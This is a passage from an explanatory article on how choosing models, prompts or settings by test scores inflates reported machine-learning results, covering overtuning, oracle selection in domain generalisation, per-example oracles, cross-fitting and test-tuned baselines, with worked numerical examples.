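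The number of tries matters least. Under the formula, going from 30 tries to 100 raises the luck from 2.04 to 2.51 standard errors, an increase of less than a quarter. Fregonara and colleagues reran one MNIST-1D network with 100 tries and still found that the inflation was small relative to the noise, with test-tuning ahead in about 46% of runs. But they also enlarged the test set from about 736 examples to 10,000, which on its own should make the luck 3.7 times smaller, so the rerun can't isolate the effect of the extra tries.

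A smarter search could overfit more. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to pick the next settings. It therefore spends more tries near the top, where luck decides the winner, and it can keep trying settings close to ones whose scores were merely lucky. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) summarises a comparison on 64 datasets by Schröder and colleagues. Bayesian optimisation produced a larger gap than random search between the score used for choosing and the score on separate test data, although its models did slightly better on that test data. The gap also grew with the number of tries.

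*Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026) reported a milder effect. It tracked several search methods over 200 tries each, and their validation and test results improved together with only minor gaps. Both studies used validation data to guide the search, but a search guided by the test set could also pick a model that scored well by luck.

Prompt search is a more recent form of tuning, in which developers try many wordings of the instructions to a language model and keep the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested it with eleven open-weight models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, using random search and DSPy, a program that writes and refines prompts. The best score that any shortlisted prompt got on the evaluation questions was, on average, 1.0 to 3.1 points above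 the paper's reference value.

Much of that inflation is not luck. It is measured against the score of a rule that spreads its choice across the shortlist, nearly evenly with the settings they used, so the advantage of a truly better prompt also counts as inflation. Another of their reporting methods is a better guide. It picks a prompt on half of the questions, scores it on the other half, and averages over ten random splits. Reporting the best score gave results 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than this method on average. That gap slightly overstates the effect of luck, because choosing on half the questions also leads to slightly worse choices.

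A difference of less than one percentage point can still reverse a conclusion. GLM-4 scored 25.5% on the mathematics questions with its default prompt and 25.7% with the best DSPy prompt, so the search seemed to help. With separate questions for choosing and scoring, the result was 24.5% to 24.8%, which suggests that the default was better.

Models with similar scores are the more serious problem. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated how inflated the top scores are on 14 public leaderboards. Their method draws a random sample of the tasks, ranks the models again on that sample, and records how far the new leader's score on the sample exceeds its score on all the tasks. They repeat this thousands of times, average the excess, and scale it down because a small sample is noisier than the full set. To test the method, they split each benchmark in half 200 times, found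 the leader on one half and rescored it on the other. The leader's score on the first half was 2.4 points too high on average, and their correction reduced the error to 0.7 points.

Xu and colleagues then applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems for models to fix. In February 2026 the leaderboard had 173 entries, and two tied for first place at 79.2%. They estimated that this score was inflated by 0.9 points. The inflation would have been about 4.9 points if all the entries had been equally good and made independent errors. It was about four-fifths smaller because the entries differed in quality and tended to find the same problems hard. An inflation of 0.9 points still matters, because the top score rose 13 times during 2025 and seven of those rises were smaller than that. Xu and colleagues could not tell the top 13 entries apart with any confidence.

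This inflation arises even if no developer tuned on the test set, because picking the top model from a ranked table is itself selection by test score. The inflation was largest on the smallest benchmarks, at 3.86 points for one with 50 tasks and 81 models, compared with 0.09 points for one with 988 tasks and 63 models.

The SWE-bench result weakens the case that tuning every model on the test set is harmless. The rankings in Fregonara and colleagues' study barely moved because the gaps between most architectures' scores were larger than the differences in how much test-tuning inflated them. New methods usually claim leads smaller than those gaps, and on a crowded leaderboard luck can decide which of a dozen entries comes first.

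The argument also depends on giving each method the same number of tries. Fregonara and colleagues gave every architecture 30. Suppose instead that researchers try 100 versions of their own method and five of an older one. If all versions are equally good and any two differ in correctness on 10% of 1,000 test questions, the best score will exceed the true accuracy by an average of 1.8 points for the new method and 0.8 for the old one. The extra tries alone give the new method a lead of about one point, so two test-tuned results may not be comparable.

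### Overtuning

Choosing by noisy scores can also make the chosen model worse, even when the test set stays untouched. Schneider and colleagues call this overtuning. During a search, developers keep the version with the best validation score so far. Each new version they keep has a better validation score than the one it replaces, but its true accuracy may be worse. Overtuning is the true error of the final choice minus the lowest true error of any version that was kept as the best during the search.

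For example, suppose the first version has a true error of 30%. After ten tries the current best has a true error of 26%, and after a hundred tries a luckier version with a true error of 27% replaces it. The overtuning is one percentage point. Schneider and colleagues also divide it by the largest improvement the search had reached, here four points, to get a relative overtuning of 0.25. A value above 1 means the final choice is worse than the first version tried.

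They reanalysed seven collections of published tuning runs, estimating true error from separate test sets. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which tuning improved the test result by less than 0.001, because the ratio is unstable for such small improvements. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning, and about 70% lost less than a tenth of the improvement. In about 10%, the search ended with a configuration worse than its starting point. One collection had almost no overtuning, while two had it in more than half of their runs.

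To find out what makes it more likely, they studied 14,400 random searches of 500 tries each on small classification datasets:

- Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, though the effect levelled off.
- With 5,000 training examples instead of 500, the odds were about half as high.
- Averaging the validation score over five repeats of 5-fold cross-validation, instead of using a single validation set, reduced the odds by nearly 40%.
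- CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, had about five times the odds of a simple linear model.

In a further comparison, two Bayesian optimisers were slightly more likely than random search to overtune, but they lost about a quarter less when they did. One of them also found better models overall. So the worry that a smarter search does more harm applies more to the reported score than to the model.

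Test-tuning inflates the reported score of a model that may be as good as any other choice, as the CIFAR-10.1 check showed. Overtuning on a validation set can instead lead a paper to report an accurate score for a model that is worse than one its developers found earlier and discarded. Choosing on a larger set reduces both problems. Stopping the search early may also help, but it made only a small difference in the analysis by Schneider and colleagues.

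Subtracting the validation-tuned model's test score from the best test score of any version can measure either inflation or the accuracy that a search missed by trusting validation scores. Researchers who study tuning often use it to estimate the missed accuracy, while Fregonara and colleagues call the result inflation. They are right to, because their validation and test sets were the same size, so choosing by either score found equally good models. In some of the searches that Schneider and colleagues analysed, the validation set had 100 examples and the test set had 5,000. Test scores were then about seven times less noisy than validation scores, so most of the difference could be real accuracy that the validation scores failed to find.

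## Choosing separately for each test domain, group or example

Test-tuning usually means picking one version for the whole test set. Some oracles use the best version for each part of the test set, or even for each question. This can raise the oracle's score but never lower it, because the best version for a part scores at least as well on that part as the version that is best overall.

Some of the gain from choosing separately can be real. Suppose a test has 500 algebra and 500 geometry questions. One model gets 80% of the algebra and 60% of the geometry right, and another does the reverse, so both score 70% overall. An oracle that picks a model for each subject scores 80%, and a developer could get the same score on new questions by sending each subject to the better model for it.

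The rest of the rise is luck. If ten versions each have a true accuracy of 72% and make independent errors, the best score among them on 1,000 questions averages 74.2%. If the oracle instead chooses separately for each of ten groups of 100 questions, it scores about 78.9%, although no version is truly better than any other on any group. The standard error within each group is √10 ≈ 3.2 times larger, so the best score exceeds 72% by about 3.2 times as much. Splitting a test into G equal groups multiplies the gain from luck by about √G, until the groups are so small that the score approaches 100%.

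### One choice per test domain

In domain generalisation, researchers train a model on several kinds of data, called domains, and test it on another kind. A model might learn to recognise dogs and guitars from photographs, paintings and cartoons, and then have to recognise them in sketches. Its developers get no data from the test domain, not even the unlabelled data that domain adaptation allows.

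This leaves them without a proper validation set, since validation data normally come from the same population as the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, noted that some earlier papers did not explain how they had chosen their settings, so the choice might have used test data. They built a testbed called DomainBed and compared nine algorithms on seven image datasets under three selection rules:

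- Under training-domain validation, researchers set aside part of every training domain, pool these parts and keep the model that scores best on the pool. This works if the test domain resembles the training domains.
- Under leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, they train with one of the training domains missing, score the model on the missing one, and repeat this for each training domain. They then retrain on all the training domains with the settings that had the best average.
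- Under test-domain validation, they keep the model that scores best on labelled data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this oracle selection and do not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

An oracle with unlimited access could train on the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz therefore allowed each algorithm 20 queries, one for each of 20 random hyperparameter settings. They trained every model for the same number of steps and scored only the final version, which ruled out early stopping on the test domain. They chose models on 20% of each domain and reported accuracy on the other 80%, so their oracle results, unlike most, benefit from information about the test domain but not from luck with the particular images used for selection. They held out each domain in turn and repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

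The table below gives the accuracy of two of the nine algorithms. Ordinary training pools the training domains and minimises the average error. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to learn features for which the same classifier works best in every training domain.

| Dataset | Ordinary training, training-domain validation | Ordinary training, oracle selection | IRM, training-domain validation | IRM, oracle selection |
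|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST (coloured digits) | 52.0% | 58.5% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Rotated MNIST (tilted digits) | 98.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 97.9% |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | 77.4% | 77.8% | 78.1% | 77.1% |
| PACS (photographs, art, cartoons, sketches) | 85.7% | 87.1% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Office-Home (objects in four styles) | 67.5% | 67.1% | 66.6% | 67.2% |
| Terra Incognita (photographs from different locations) | 47.2% | 52.7% | 47.9% | 50.9% |
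| DomainNet (345 classes in six styles) | 41.2% | 41.6% | 35.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 67.0% | 68.9% | 66.0% | 69.2% |

Oracle selection raised the averages by about two points, and for ordinary training most of the gain came from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita. But across all nine algorithms and seven datasets, it gave a lower score than training-domain validation in 9 of 63 cases. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had warned that their oracle results could be too high, because oracle selection uses the test domain, or too low, because the query limit leaves fewer settings to choose from.

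### Why the oracle gained so much on Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST sorts handwritten digits into two classes and flips a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Each digit is coloured red or green. Colour matches the label for 90% of the images in one domain and 80% in another, but the relationship is reversed in the third, where colour matches only 10% of the time.

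When researchers hold out the reversed domain, the validation data come from the two domains where colour predicts the label. A model that relies on colour is right on about 85% of those images, which is more than a model that relies on shape can achieve. Training-domain validation therefore favours models that rely on colour, and they are wrong on about 90% of the held-out images. Oracle selection can instead pick a version that relies on shape, because it uses labelled data from the test domain, where the colour rule is reversed. Much of its gain here comes from this information about the test domain.

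Oracle selection changed which algorithm looked better on Colored MNIST. IRM was 11.7 points ahead of ordinary training under oracle selection but 0.2 points behind under training-domain validation. IRM's small lead in the oracle averages comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six, ordinary training was ahead by about 1.8 points even with oracle selection. When the same selection rule was used for every algorithm, none beat ordinary training by more than a point on average. A paper that compared oracle-selected IRM with ordinary training selected by training-domain validation would report a lead of 18 points on Colored MNIST. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and avoid comparing them with baselines tuned without an oracle.

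Oracle-level accuracy on Colored MNIST proved possible without any test-domain data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*, trained a network to extract whatever helps to tell the training domains apart once the label is known, which on this dataset is the colour. They then matched each validation image with one of the same colour but the opposite label, so that colour no longer predicted the label, and balanced the training images in the same way. Ordinary training on the balanced data averaged 71.2% over the three test domains, slightly above the 70.2% average of oracle-selected IRM, and reached 69.7% on the reversed domain. The accuracy an oracle gets by choosing among one algorithm's trained models is therefore not an upper bound for other algorithms.

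Training a model on the test domain sets a different limit from using that domain only to choose a model. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared algorithms on data from several groups of hospitals and included two models trained on data from the test site. They call these models' scores an "informal upper bound" and point out that a model trained only on the test site will pick up whatever misleading patterns hold there. On the reversed domain of Colored MNIST, such a model could learn the reversed colour rule and score 90%, 15 points above the most any model ignoring colour could reach. Zhang and colleagues also tried a compromise between honest and oracle selection, choosing models on one extra site that they used for nothing else.

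### Measuring the leak with several test domains

DomainBed chooses settings separately for each test domain, although a deployed model has to handle all of them. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much an oracle gains from choosing separately. They used DomainNet and NICO++, a dataset of 88,866 photographs of 60 classes in six contexts, such as grass and water. They split the six domains of each dataset into two groups of three, trained on one group and tested on the other.

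They defined the leak as the test accuracy of the model the oracle chose minus the test accuracy of the model chosen on validation data from the training domains. Their oracle simply picked the model with the highest test accuracy, so its reported accuracy can reflect luck as well as information about the test domain.

| Test domains | Leak with one choice per domain | Leak with one choice for all three | Reduction |
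|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet: quick drawings, photographs, sketches | 0.82 points | 0.53 points | 35% |
| DomainNet: clip art, infographics, paintings | 0.07 points | 0.04 points | 38% |
| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 points | 0.72 points | 42% |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim light | 0.49 points | 0.10 points | 79% |

The NICO++ domains average about 15,000 photographs each. At 75% accuracy, even the best of 60 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.8 points too high. Luck can't easily explain the whole 1.26-point leak, so some settings probably suited those domains better. The smaller leaks could be due to luck alone.

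Yu and colleagues recommend testing each trained model on several domains, because one setting can rarely suit all of them equally well. This also guards against a leak that DomainBed's rules can't stop: researchers can narrow the range of settings in advance after seeing what works on the test domains. In their revised leaderboards, which use two test domains per model on the larger datasets, the algorithm Fishr fell from third place to eighth or sixth, depending on the network. The drop may not be due to the use of several test domains, because Yu and colleagues also replaced the pretrained starting networks.

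An oracle can also gain by choosing when to stop training, which DomainBed's oracle isn't allowed to do. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) compares the checkpoint chosen by honest validation in each 10,000-step training run with the checkpoint that scores best on the target data. In one comparison, honest validation recovered about 53% of the available gain in one test setting and 26% in another. One network was 1.03 points behind ordinary training under honest selection and 2.80 points ahead of it under oracle selection. The paper treats the unrecovered gain as something better selection rules could reach, but part of it may be luck, because the best checkpoint is chosen and scored on the same data.

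Researchers still use oracle selection, with varying care. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from body sensors, relies mainly on training-domain validation. It also reports results with oracle selection, but warns that this isn't a valid benchmarking method. *Bayesian Cross-Modal Alignment Learning for Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) uses test-domain validation for Colored MNIST and training-domain validation for Office-Home, so its results on the two datasets measure different things. *PEER pressure* (2025) follows earlier work in tuning its hyperparameters on the test data, but also reports results with validation sets made from the training domain.

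### When validation picks the wrong model

Validation data can still help choose a model when the test data are very different, as long as the same models perform best on both. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this on biological data in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*. For each task, they trained 48 networks with different settings and compared their ranking on validation data with their ranking on deployment data, which differ systematically from the training data. They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

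For predicting molecular properties, the correlation was between 0.44 and 0.77, so validation was still useful. The correlation was 0.19 for predicting the effect of unseen drugs, and close to zero for two tasks of predicting how well variants of a protein work. On one of the protein tasks, Hydrophobic Core, the network selected by validation had a mean squared error of 22.92 on the deployment data, while the best of the 48 networks had 20.58. On the drug task, the oracle's error was 8.4% lower than that of a random pick, but every practical selection method did about as well as picking at random.

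Luck alone doesn't explain the gap on Hydrophobic Core. In repeated runs with new data splits and new networks, the oracle consistently selected the same kind of network, about four times as wide as the one validation selected and trained with a learning rate about twice as high. A plausible reason is that validation data from the training range can't show which network extrapolates well. The networks learned from poorly performing variants and had to predict much better ones, and every training variant was worse than every deployment variant. Choosing by the number of parameters beat validation on this task, which suggests that a rule without deployment labels could reach part of the headroom.

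On Amylase, the other protein task, an oracle can choose a useless model. Always predicting the average of the training values gave a lower error on the deployment data than nearly all the networks did. Some networks had collapsed during training and gave almost the same output for every protein. They ranked badly on validation but well on deployment, so an oracle choosing by squared error would favour them, even though their outputs didn't separate good variants from bad ones.

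### One choice per difficulty level

In *GraphInstruct*, Wei, Xiang and colleagues (2026) used a finer oracle, which takes each language model's highest-scoring prompting strategy on each of a benchmark's six levels. The benchmark has 800 instructions for writing out graphs (networks of nodes joined by edges), such as "Generate a tree with 5 nodes," and a program scores the output on each level from 0 to 1. They ran eleven models with four strategies: the instruction alone, with three worked examples, with a request to think step by step, and with examples that include the reasoning.

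The table below gives the scores of GPT-4o-mini, one of the weaker models.

| Level | Weight in overall score | Instruction alone | Examples | Step by step | Examples with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 0.05 | 0.852 | 0.867 | 0.880 | 0.841 |
| One constraint | 0.10 | 0.898 | 0.852 | 0.920 | 0.889 |
| Several constraints | 0.15 | 0.585 | 0.427 | 0.726 | 0.451 |
| Numerical targets | 0.20 | 0.793 | 0.802 | 0.804 | 0.654 |
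| Realistic networks | 0.25 | 0.744 | 0.798 | 0.735 | 0.741 |
| Editing in several steps | 0.25 | 0.750 | 0.759 | 0.781 | 0.801 |
| Overall | 1.00 | 0.752 | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.715 |

An oracle restricted to one strategy would select step-by-step prompting and score 0.784. The per-level oracle reaches 0.805 by switching to examples for realistic networks and to examples with reasoning for editing. Some of these choices reflect real differences between the strategies. Worked examples raised the score on realistic networks for all eleven models, by 0.069 on average. Other choices are nearly arbitrary, such as the one for numerical targets, where the scores were 0.804 and 0.802.

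The oracle chose its strategies on the same 800 instructions that it was scored on, so its row may be too high. Cross-fitting is a way to find out. *BRIDGE* (2026), a paper on approving updates to clinical models, describes it as separating the data used to choose from the data used to judge. For this oracle it works as follows:

1. Divide the instructions into five parts. Keep instructions that are near-copies of each other in the same part, or the choice can still profit from the questions used to judge it.
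2. Set one part aside. On the other four, find the best strategy for each level.
3. Score those strategies on the part set aside.
4. Repeat until each part has been set aside once, and average the five scores.

Cross-fitting scores every instruction but never uses an instruction to choose the strategy applied to it. If two strategies are equally good, the ordinary oracle still gains by picking whichever scored higher by chance, while the cross-fitted oracle gains nothing on average. The cross-fitted score estimates the performance of the selection procedure rather than of one fixed set of choices, because the five rounds may choose differently.

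Wei and colleagues grouped the instructions by the template that had produced them, once by type of constraint, which gave 63 templates, and once by both type and wording, which gave 238. With 63 templates, the cross-fitted oracle scored 0.030 to 0.068 lower than the original for every model, and they conclude that the oracle row was about 0.04 to 0.06 too high. With 238 templates, which they regard as a check on near-copies, the change was between −0.015 and +0.011.

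Choosing on the test instructions can't explain a drop that large. Each model had 30 choices, one for each level in each round. For Llama-3.3-70B, only one of the 30 differed from the original oracle's choice, but the score fell by 0.056. If the five rounds count equally, one choice affects at most a fifth of a level with a weight of 0.25, so it could lower the overall score by at most 0.05, even if the result there fell from perfect to zero. This model's strategies differ by about 0.10 at most on any level, so a more realistic drop is 0.005.

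The finer grouping also points to a problem with the calculation. The cross-fitted score was higher than the oracle's for three models, which is impossible if a level's score is a plain average over its instructions. If one round chooses a different strategy from the original oracle, that strategy did at least as well on the four parts used to choose it but no better on all five together, so it can't be better on the part set aside. The two calculations must therefore count the instructions differently. Some parts may contain few or no instructions from a level, and some of the benchmark's measures compare a whole set of graphs with a reference collection, so averaging their scores across parts doesn't generally give the score for the full set. Scoring a single fixed strategy in the same five parts would show how much of the drop is unrelated to selection.

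The size of the correction matters because Wei and colleagues compare the oracle with their own method, which scored 0.035 to 0.050 higher on three models. Their method chooses a prompting strategy for each instruction from a 168-entry table, which they built from scores on the same 800 test instructions. They nevertheless argue that the true lead is 0.08 to 0.11, on the grounds that the oracle had seen the test instructions and their method had not. Without the table, the method has a program check each graph and asks the model to correct its mistakes. This version beat the oracle by 0.005 on two models and 0.024 on the third. The checks also come from the benchmark's scoring program, whereas a deployed system would have to work out the constraints from the wording of the request.

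### One choice per question

A per-example oracle needs only one right answer among its candidates. Suppose ten programs each pick one of four options at random. Each is wrong with probability 0.75, and all ten are wrong with probability 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056. The oracle's score is

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94.4%

although none of the programs knows anything. For comparison, an oracle that has to pick one of the ten guessers for a whole test of 1,000 questions scores about 27% on average, and one that picks a guesser for each group of 100 questions scores about 32%.

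The oracle does so well because its choices contain information about the labels. Choosing one of ten candidates can convey up to log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits per question, and identifying the right option out of four takes only 2. The row is an upper bound on every rule for choosing among the ten candidates, but the bound is useless here. The guesses are unrelated to the right answers, so any rule that can't see the labels is right 25% of the time, whether it takes a majority vote or uses the most powerful model to judge the candidates, and it can't gain any of the 69 points of headroom.

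Several things affect how much of a per-example oracle is luck:

- With more candidates, there is more luck. Two guessers give the oracle 44%, five give 76% and twenty give 99.7%.
- With more possible answers, there is less. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, ten random guessers give the oracle only about 1%.
- Candidates that repeat each other add nothing. Ten copies of one guess still score 25%, so a higher oracle score can mean that the candidates are more varied without being any better.

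If the systems answer differently each time, a form of cross-fitting can remove the luck. Researchers can ask every system each question twice, use the first answers to pick a system for each question, and score that system's second answer. For the ten guessers, the score falls from 94% to 25%, because a guesser that was right once is no more likely to be right again. If different systems reliably solve different questions, most of the oracle's advantage will remain. Wei and colleagues drew five outputs for every instruction, so they could have tested a per-instruction oracle this way.

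### An audit of view selection

Sukumar and Thayasiyam study image classifiers that choose some of 64 cropped copies of each image, called views, and average the predictions on them. The classifiers use CLIP, a model that can sort images into any categories a user names. Most methods keep the views with the lowest entropy, those where the model puts most of its probability on a few classes. Choosing the views mattered most. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs in 200 classes, it added 18.94 points of accuracy, while a further step that adjusts the model to each image lowered accuracy by 0.03 points.

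On ImageNet-A, an oracle that uses the true label to pick views raised accuracy from 61.5% to 83.4%. Across the seven reported combinations of dataset and image network, the gain ranged from 12.4 to 26.8 percentage points.

Sukumar and Thayasiyam tested whether low entropy could find the views that the oracle picks. They looked at reducible errors, which are images that the averaged prediction gets wrong even though at least one view gets them right. These made up 49% to 73% of all errors. For each image, they calculated how often a randomly chosen correct view had lower entropy than a randomly chosen wrong one. Over all images, this happened 79% of the time with one image network and 74% with another. On the reducible errors, it happened 50% of the time with both, which is no better than chance.

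This result could have been an artefact of how they picked the images. Confident views tend to agree, so choosing images on which the average is wrong might also choose images on which the confident views are wrong. To check this, they split the 64 views into two random halves, used one half to decide whether an image was a reducible error, and measured entropy only on the other half. The results differed by at most 0.3 percentage points from those without the split.

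Under the same split, they compared the accuracy of three ways to pick views on the reducible errors:

| How the views were picked | Accuracy on reducible errors |
|---|---|
| At random | 17.17% |
| By lowest entropy | 20.15% |
| By an oracle with the true label | 84.03% |

Entropy gained 2.98 points out of a possible 66.86, or 4.5%. The gain is small but probably not zero, since its 95% interval is 1.28 to 4.72 points. The oracle's 84% applies only to images that already had a correct view in the other half, and its accuracy over all images is lower on most of the datasets.

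It is harder to say how much of the remaining 64 points any selection rule could gain. Blind guessing can't explain the oracle's score, because 32 random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one for only 15% of images. But a model that can't reliably tell three similar dog breeds apart could predict each of them on some of the 32 views. The oracle would then nearly always find the right answer, even if no crop showed the dog any better than another. This would add headroom that no rule could use without the label.

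Sukumar and Thayasiyam also used the true labels to train a simple model that predicts, from a view's output, how much probability the view gave to the correct class. When the model was given only the sorted probabilities, which show how confident the view is but not which class it favours, selecting views by its predictions closed 8.4% of the gap between random picking and the oracle. When it was also given which probability belonged to which class, this rose to 21.7%. These are averages over 40 combinations of dataset and image network, and a more powerful predictor might do better.

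Their own method ranks views partly by how much of the original image each crop contains, which is already available when the software makes the crop. They chose its two settings by cross-fitting, so no image's label influenced the settings used to score that image. Average accuracy over 15 datasets rose from 63.2% to 64.2%, and 14 of the 15 improved. The entropy rule they compared it with used its published settings without tuning, so part of the gain may come from having two settings to adjust.

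## Why papers report oracle rows, and what the gap to them shows

Researchers report oracle rows, even though nobody can deploy an oracle and part of its score may be luck, because the headroom helps them judge how big a gain is, where a system fails, and whether a comparison was fair. Headroom is the gap between an ordinary score and the oracle's. Each of these uses depends on an assumption about how the oracle got its score.

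### A scale for a small gain

A two-point gain is hard to judge on its own. Over a 70% baseline, it is most of the possible improvement if the best achievable score is 73%, but only a small part if 99% is achievable. An oracle row gives readers an estimate of the best achievable score, so they can judge how large the gain is.

The argument assumes that a method without the answers could get near the oracle. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested a version of this assumption for systems like those Garrepalli studied, which detect images from unfamiliar classes. Some researchers train a detector on some images from an unfamiliar dataset, test it on others from the same dataset, and report its score as the gain still available to everyone else. The detector can't do well just by memorising images, but it can still learn to recognise the dataset.

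Lee and Kang compared this with a stricter test, in which they fitted the detector on all the other unfamiliar datasets and scored it on the same images. As a reference point they used their own score, VarRatio, which uses no unfamiliar images and has no adjustable setting. The figures are AUROC in percent (guessing gives 50), averaged over 11 networks for ImageNet and 6 for CIFAR-100.

| Detector | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
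|---|---|---|
| VarRatio, no fitting | 89.13 | 80.84 |
| Linear detector fitted on the dataset it is scored on | 98.91 | 94.51 |
| Same detector fitted on the other datasets | 91.65 | 74.70 |

On ImageNet the apparent headroom was 9.78 points, but it fell to 2.52 points on a dataset the detector had not seen. On CIFAR-100 the apparent headroom was 13.67 points, but in the same test the detector scored 6.14 points below the reference. Practitioners don't know where unfamiliar images will come from, so the last row is the relevant one. Using the middle row as a scale would have made every existing method look much further from its limit than it was.

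### Finding a good candidate and picking it

Many systems produce several candidates and keep one. A low final score can mean that no candidate was good or that the system kept the wrong one. An oracle that chooses among the same candidates helps to separate these cases. If even the oracle scores badly, a better selection rule can't fix the problem, and the developers should work on producing better candidates.

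A low oracle score can rule out a fault in selection more firmly than a high one can establish it. A high score shows that good candidates were present, but a selection rule that can't see the labels may have no way to find them, as with the ten random guessers whose per-example oracle scored 94%.

*A Review on Quantile Regression for Stochastic Computer Experiments* (Torossian, Faivre and colleagues, 2020) applied the same reasoning to hyperparameters. It compared six kinds of model for predicting the quantiles of a simulation with random outputs. One simulation estimates sunflower yield under a randomly drawn year of weather, and its 10% quantile is the yield that only one year in ten falls below. Researchers normally choose a model's hyperparameters with cross-validation or a likelihood function. The oracle versions used the hyperparameters that brought the predictions closest to the true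 quantiles, which could be calculated because four of the five problems were invented and the fifth had only 190 years of weather to draw from.

Researchers want a method to be both flexible and easy to tune, but an ordinary score reflects both qualities together. If a method does badly under ordinary tuning and well under oracle tuning, it is hard to tune. If it does badly under both, they treat it as too rigid for the problem.

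A poor oracle score is evidence only against the versions of a method that the researchers tried. To save computing time, they tuned only the most important settings and fixed the others. Their neural networks all had one hidden layer, so a deeper network might still do well even if theirs scored poorly. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, they tuned only the size of the trees' leaves. If the search also fails to find the best settings, the oracle score will be too low, and a method that is only hard to tune will look inflexible.

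### Judging the selection rule

Sometimes papers study the selection rule itself. Researchers who estimate causal effects need such studies more than most, because they can't check their estimates on real data. Suppose they want to know how much a training programme changed each person's chance of finding work. Each person either took part or didn't, so one of the two outcomes is always missing, and a model that predicts the observed outcomes well may still get the programme's effect wrong.

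Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, compared model selection rules on four benchmark datasets. Most of these datasets include the outcomes that normally can't be observed, because their makers simulated them or had a stand-in such as the other twin's outcome. They trained many models, used each rule to pick one with only the information available in practice, and scored the pick against the true effects. Their oracle is the model with the lowest test error, and they call the difference between its error and that of the rule's pick the regret.

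An oracle row used this way can show that one rule is much better than another. Machlanski and colleagues used kernel ridge regression, a method for fitting smooth curves, on IHDP, a dataset about a childcare programme for infants. The oracle's error on individual effects was 0.65. A rule that filled in each child's missing outcome from the most similar child in the other group came close, at 0.75. A rule that trained a second effect model and treated its estimates as the truth had an error of 1.31. These are averages over ten versions of the dataset, with standard errors between 0.2 and 0.5.

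Regret can also be almost entirely coincidence. The table below covers a simple estimator, a single model that takes the treatment as an input. The Twins dataset concerns the effect of being the heavier twin on infant deaths, and News concerns the effect of reading on a phone rather than a computer. Lower values are better.

| Dataset and error measured | Model chosen by prediction error on observed outcomes | Model chosen by the oracle |
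|---|---|---|
| Twins, average effect | 0.039 | 0.000 |
| Twins, individual effects | 0.319 | 0.317 |
| News, average effect | 0.156 | 0.027 |
| News, individual effects | 1.729 | 1.688 |

On Twins, the oracle removes all of the error in the average effect but less than 1% of the error in individual effects, using the same data and pool of models. The average effect is one number, so a large pool is likely to contain a model that matches it by chance. Decision trees alone had 154 combinations of settings. If 154 independent estimates had errors spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the smallest absolute error would average about 0.0006.

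Machlanski and colleagues call their oracle weak because they compute it from a test sample rather than the whole population, and they expect it to be close enough if the sample is representative. A larger test sample wouldn't remove this coincidence, because the chosen model's average effect is correct for that population. With new training data, the same settings would probably miss. The errors on individual effects are therefore better evidence than the zeros for their conclusion that existing selection rules leave a lot of accuracy unused.

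### Tuning the baselines on the test set

When a paper compares a new method with older ones, readers may suspect that the authors tuned their own method carefully and the others carelessly. The authors can address this by giving the older methods an unfair advantage.

Lee and Kang did this when they compared VarRatio with ten existing detectors. Four of the ten (GEN, KNN, ViM and ReAct) have a constant that must be chosen. In KNN, which measures how far an image lies from its k-th nearest training image, the constant is k. For each network, Lee and Kang tried a range of values (1 to 1,000 for k) and kept the one that did best on the test sets. VarRatio has no constant to choose. They argue that a baseline that loses even when tuned on the test sets would lose under any protocol.

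| Unfamiliar images | VarRatio | GEN, test-tuned | KNN, test-tuned | ViM, test-tuned | ReAct, test-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, similar to the known classes | 81.98 | 79.89 | 76.05 | 76.86 | 75.74 |
| ImageNet, very different | 93.82 | 90.09 | 89.66 | 91.20 | 86.49 |
| CIFAR-100, similar to the known classes | 76.54 | 78.94 | 78.00 | 75.35 | 77.81 |
| CIFAR-100, very different | 82.84 | 77.19 | 80.05 | 81.27 | 78.66 |

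The argument is arithmetically sound, since a constant tuned on the test set can't score lower there than one chosen fairly from the same range. It doesn't depend on any assumption about luck, because luck can only help the baseline.

This argument holds only if the fair choice lies within the range the authors tried and they chose the constant by the number they report. A constant chosen for the best average over all the test sets may not be the best for the similar images alone, so a fair procedure could in principle beat it in a single row of this table. The conclusion also applies only to these test sets. VarRatio's score on them could be partly luck, although probably not much, since most of the unfamiliar datasets have between 5,640 and 49,000 images.

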